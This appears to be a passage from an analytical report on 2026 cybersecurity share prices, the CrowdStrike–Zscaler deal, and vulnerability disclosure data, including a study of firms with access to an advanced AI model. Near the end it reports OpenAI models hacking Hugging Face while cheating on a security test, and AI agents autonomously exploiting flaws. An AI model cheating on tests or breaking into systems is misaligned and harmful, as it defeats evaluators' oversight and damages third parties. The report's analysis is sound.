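The fear from February returned in a stronger form, because Claude Code Security had been a scanner for programmers, and such scanners were a sideline for the large listed companies. OpenAI was also CrowdStrike's partner. In June CrowdStrike had promoted itself as the only security company chosen as a launch partner for both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both labs belonged to Project QuiltWorks, a group CrowdStrike had organised to help customers repair flaws found by AI. Forrester had warned in April about vendors depending on an AI company they could not influence, and now OpenAI was entering their market.

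CrowdStrike's record quarter does not show whether investors were right to worry, because it ended on 31 October, 17 days after the fall, and most of its contracts would have been under negotiation well before the fall. Sales in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.

On Friday 16 October, two days after the fall over OpenAI, the sector fell again because investors questioned how technology companies would pay for their AI spending. At around 1 p.m. Palo Alto was down 7% at $343.31, SentinelOne 9% and Zscaler 6%, according to Moadel (2026), in *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread*. The First Trust fund had lost 4%, compared with 1.7% for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. The day before, the bank Citi had raised its price target for Palo Alto after a survey in which technology chiefs said AI was increasing their security spending.

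Moadel blamed the financing worries and did not mention OpenAI. Because both came in the same week, it is hard to say how much of Friday's selling each caused. Doubts about who will pay for data centres do not obviously explain why Palo Alto fell four times as much as the Nasdaq, unless investors had come to see security companies as part of the AI boom.

### The November election

On Thursday 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, investors sold shares in chip companies and then in the software companies that had gained most from AI. Candidates of both parties had attacked AI data centres during the campaign. By early afternoon the Nasdaq composite was down more than 5%. Moadel (2026), in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, reported CrowdStrike at $218.24, with Okta down 10% and Fortinet down much less.

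If we take the Nasdaq's loss as 5% and use the same beta as before, CrowdStrike's abnormal return at that point was about

−9 − (1.06 × −5) = −3.7%,

almost the same as on the day after the Mythos leak. The direction of the worry had reversed, however. In March investors sold CrowdStrike because AI was advancing faster than they had thought. In November they sold it because politicians might slow AI down. Meanwhile, software companies whose shares had already suffered from fear of AI "are barely moving", Moadel wrote.

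September's rise is hard to reconcile with this, since calls to slow AI had apparently lifted the shares then. Perhaps investors distinguished between pausing the most dangerous models and blocking the data centres that run every customer's AI. A simpler possibility is that the moves had several causes and reporters, writing afterwards, attributed them to the day's most prominent AI news.

### CrowdStrike buys Zscaler

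On Monday 23 November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, the largest acquisition of a cybersecurity company on record. It will pay entirely in stock, giving 1.135 of its own shares for each Zscaler share. At Friday's close that was worth $260.41, 34% more than Zscaler's price of $194.82, according to Morningstar's *CrowdStrike to Buy Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Stock Swap* (2026). Zscaler's shareholders will own about 15.9% of the combined company.

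The business case is that CrowdStrike protects machines, Zscaler protects the connections between them, and CrowdStrike wants to train its security models on data from both. It also hopes to sell to about 8,000 Zscaler customers who do not yet use its products, and to offer both companies' products under one Flex contract. The firms already had more than 2,000 customers in common and 16 technical links between their products.

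The deal was also financially attractive to CrowdStrike, because its shares were valued so highly that it could buy a lot of revenue with few of them. BTIG had forecast in April that Zscaler's ARR would reach $4.355 billion in the year to July 2027. CrowdStrike was offering about ten times that amount, while the market valued CrowdStrike at about 35 times its expected ARR for January 2027.

CrowdStrike's shares fell after it announced that it would buy Zscaler. They were down 7.78% at $211.60 before the market opened, according to The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026). ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026) reported a fall of more than 8%, and a German report, *CrowdStrike-Aktie -10%* (2026), gave a fall of 10% on Monday morning after a 6% loss on Friday. The 7.78% fall was worth about $18 billion, more than the premium of roughly $11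 billion that CrowdStrike was offering. Investors may have disliked the cost and difficulty of combining two large companies, or taken the all-share offer as a sign that management thought its own shares expensive. CrowdStrike published its record quarterly results at almost the same time, so nobody can tell how the shares would have reacted to the results alone.

Zscaler jumped more than 20% to $235.50 before the opening. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) noted that this was well below the offer's value of $260.41 and connected the gap with doubts about whether competition regulators would allow the deal. Most of the gap has a simpler cause. The offer is a fixed number of CrowdStrike shares, so it loses value when they do. With CrowdStrike down 7%, the offer was worth about $242:

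1.135 × $229.44 × 0.93 ≈ $242

Zscaler was trading less than 3% below the offer price. That is a small discount for a deal that needs approval from regulators and shareholders and is not expected by the companies to complete before August 2027. Judging by these early prices, investors seemed to think it would go through.

Zscaler had been among the hardest-hit companies in April and had lost a quarter of its value on one day's news in May. Even after CrowdStrike's fall, the offer was about 70% above Zscaler's share price at the end of March. CrowdStrike could afford it because investors had changed their minds about AI and security much more completely in its case than in Zscaler's.

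Security shares jumped on 3 December, when Zscaler rose 14.27%, Palo Alto 14.17% and CrowdStrike 13.53%, according to *Defense Stocks Wrap Up December 3, 2026* (2026). CrowdStrike's gain was bigger than its loss on any day of the spring sell-offs. The article's keywords include an advisory from two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, and AI threats to encryption. Either could have led investors to buy security shares, but keywords are weak evidence of a cause. Zscaler's gain adds little information, because its price now follows CrowdStrike's while investors expect the deal to close.

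## What happened to software flaws once defenders had the model

Public vulnerability records now allow a partial test of two arguments from the spring. One assumed that AI would leave fewer software flaws to protect against, and the other that attackers would use flaws faster than defenders could respond.

### Many more published flaws

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 large software makers and open-source projects added to the CVE catalogue. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, they had never published more than about 490 in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

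The next table covers every organisation that can add flaws to the catalogue. It uses the monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Month | High or critical | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
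| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

The monthly count of published flaws dipped in April, when the announcement came, and most of the rise came from June onwards. Some delay is normal, because finders usually give a software maker up to 90 days to write a patch before they publish. The rise was still larger than specialists expected. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a June forecast for the whole year, but the year's total passed it in September and reached about 106,000 by the end of November.

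AI did not cause all of the rise. Help Net Security noted that GitHub and the security company VulnCheck had been adding old records to the catalogue, and that more people were looking for flaws. But these old records can explain little of the rise among Epoch AI's 21 organisations, because that group leaves out VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for its own products. Microsoft alone fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, three times as many as in June, according to CyberScoop (2026).

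Each repair removes a flaw, but nobody knows how many remain or how many new ones programmers are adding.

### More found than published

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic had not named Cloudflare as a partner in April, so at least one company counted as a non-partner in the comparison of April share prices had the model by May, and perhaps during the sell-off.

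Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were both real and serious. This suggests that around 3,900 of the 6,202 deserved the rating. Anthropic published no similar check of the partners' 10,000 findings.

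Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the open-source programs, and they had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

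The low number of patches was understandable in May, when most of the 90-day periods were still running, but it was harder to explain later. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) could locate only 126 of the 23,019 findings in the CVE catalogue. More than 150 findings had passed their publication deadline, and Anthropic had not updated its public ledger since May. These figures support David Lindner's argument in April that repairing flaws is harder than finding them.

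### How the Mosk study compared firms

Total flaw counts cannot separate the effect of Mythos from everything else that changed in 2026. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026), of Queen Mary University of London, tried to isolate that effect by comparing firms that had the model with firms that could not get it. The study used records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all came from the CVE catalogue, and 720 appeared only in China's national database.

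The 13 firms with access were Anthropic, the eleven launch partners it had named, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join later. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also barred, did not change the result, but those firms published only ten flaws in the period.

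The method compares growth rates. Suppose firms with access go from 30 flaws a month to 90, while firms without it go from 10 to 15. The first group's count tripled and the second's grew by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). The estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Mosk found no clear divergence in the months before the partners had access, and no effect when repeating the calculation with a launch date one year earlier.

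Chinese firms are still an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and must follow Chinese rules on publishing flaws. A second comparison therefore used 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Fortinet, Zscaler, Tenable and Okta. It ends in May 2026 because Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 unnamed organisations on 2 June. The 26 include Cloudflare, which had the model by May. Including any firm that had the model makes the effect of access look smaller than it was.

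### Disclosures doubled and repairs kept pace

In the six months after the launch, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to two and a half times their earlier level. The increase also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a payslip page that never checks whether the visitor has logged in.

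The other comparisons gave smaller effects. The increase was about 40% relative to the 26 large firms, partly because this comparison stops just before the steepest rise. It was about 63% in another test, in which Mosk allowed for the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6, available to American firms from February, had already raised disclosures. That test may understate the effect of Mythos, since partners were already using it in March and some of its effect would be attributed to Opus 4.6. Mythos seems to have raised disclosures, but "more than doubled" is near the top of the range of estimates.

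The typical time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply clearing out old reports. Their own security teams found about 32 published flaws per firm each month, up from 4.

In April, investors had reason to worry that the model would find flaws in security products too. Mosk's monthly averages for some of the vendors are mixed:

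| Company | Access at launch | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | yes | 5.3 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| CrowdStrike | yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fortinet | not named | 16.0 | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Rapid7 | not named | 0.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Tenable | not named | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Okta | not named | 0.3 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

Palo Alto's figure nearly tripled, which is consistent with a company searching its own firewalls with a better tool. Customers might prefer a supplier that finds flaws in its own products to one that finds none. Such flaws would damage a vendor if attackers used them before the vendor found them. Garrity lists Palo Alto, Fortinet, Cisco and Check Point among the makers of network devices with newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

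Mosk measured repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to software makers and records when it reports each flaw and when the maker fixes it. Firms with access to the model took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also found that the teams that distribute versions of Linux passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

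These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published yet. The 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, and at that rate publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from a larger group of organisations, and software makers don't publish every flaw they fix. The finding that repairs kept pace therefore doesn't rule out a large backlog of unpublished, unrepaired flaws.

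### Outside researchers and bug bounties

Many software makers pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid flaw they report. Outside researchers had no access to Mythos, but some of the firms whose code they searched now did. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers whom software makers had credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected from the record of researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no more likely to stop reporting flaws.

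Outside reports to the firms with access roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 published flaws per firm each month. Most of the growth came from people with no credited flaws in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, though the records don't show this. The 57% decline describes how specialists in these firms' code did relative to other researchers, not how many reports bug bounty programmes received. For a typical specialist, it amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Some of the decline may have begun in 2025, before the launch.

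The immediate result for companies that run bounty programmes, such as Bugcrowd, is more reports to check, many of them poor. VulnCheck (2026) said the reports sent to its own service "started as slop" and then improved, while the volume stayed high. David Brumley of Bugcrowd had predicted that AI would increase the total amount of security work, and the number of reports so far fits his prediction. The study has no data on researchers' earnings, so it cannot show whether bounties became less profitable.

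### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, about 1.4% of published flaws in the software of firms with access to the model were exploited within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably.

Suppose a firm publishes 100 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 2 of them. The next month, a better tool lets the firm publish 300 flaws, and attackers again exploit 2. The share exploited falls from 2% to 0.67%, but the number stays the same because nobody was using the 200 additional flaws. If the firm had also found one of the two exploited flaws before attackers did, the number would have fallen to 1.

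Mosk calls this effect "dilution". Both before and after the launch, the firms with access published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, while total disclosures in this sample rose by two thirds or more. A rise of two thirds alone would lower the share exploited within three months by 40%. The estimated fall in that share, compared with the 26 large firms, was again about two thirds, so the number of exploited flaws may have fallen somewhat relative to those firms, but the estimate is too imprecise to show it.

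Mosk describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established" because it is based on only 13 firms. Mosk could compare the count only with the 26 large firms, because attacks on Chinese products usually come to light much later, a median of 175 days after publication. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. The number of zero-days also showed no detectable drop, at about four a month. Attackers had probably developed most of these before the launch, so any benefit from finding flaws first could take longer to appear.

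VulnCheck's wider count gives a similar result. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of published flaws had risen 45% from the previous six months. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. The two findings are not fully independent, because Mosk also used VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws.

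Customers of vulnerability management vendors face a list of flaws that is growing much faster than the number they urgently need to fix. In August, Microsoft fixed 418 flaws, only one of which attackers were already using (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). That strengthens the case for the rankings that Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 sell. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA and VulnCheck both publish free lists of exploited flaws, so the vendors have to predict which flaw attackers will use next, or show customers which machines have it.

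Prediction is difficult because the additional flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones. A standard scoring system gave them about the same chance of exploitation, and researchers published working attack code for them at about the same rate. Customers may also have less time to patch. Garrity reported that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CISA now advises fixing the riskiest flaws within three days. Mosk's study has no data on whether customers installed the patches.

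### Attacks with AI's help

Attackers could use AI without Mythos. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day attack program that the company believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thought that finding it first might have prevented this. A Google analyst told Axios (*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026) that there were "probably many more" for every case they could trace to AI. This can't be checked against catalogues of exploited flaws, because they don't record who or what wrote each attack.

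By November, reports described attacks becoming more automated. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one system had attacked flaws without human input. Patches for those flaws already existed, so the attacks depended on customers who had not installed them. Forrester had warned in April about attackers using new patches to develop attacks at scale. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that other groups were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

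The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Victims are more likely to investigate and report attacks that got in, so these five cases are not a reliable measure of how often such attacks succeed.

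AI also broke into a company without a criminal being involved. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Epoch AI reported that the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. The break-in is an argument for products that watch for suspicious behaviour.

These incidents are consistent with a flat count of exploited flaws, because a catalogue counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. It also does not record how fast attackers move after breaking in. Mosk's results are therefore good evidence against the fear that publishing more flaws would quickly give attackers more to exploit, but they are little help in judging whether CrowdStrike's or SentinelOne's products can stop a faster intruder.

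Defenders may also have had only a short lead. Attackers had no access to Mythos in the months that Mosk studied. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.
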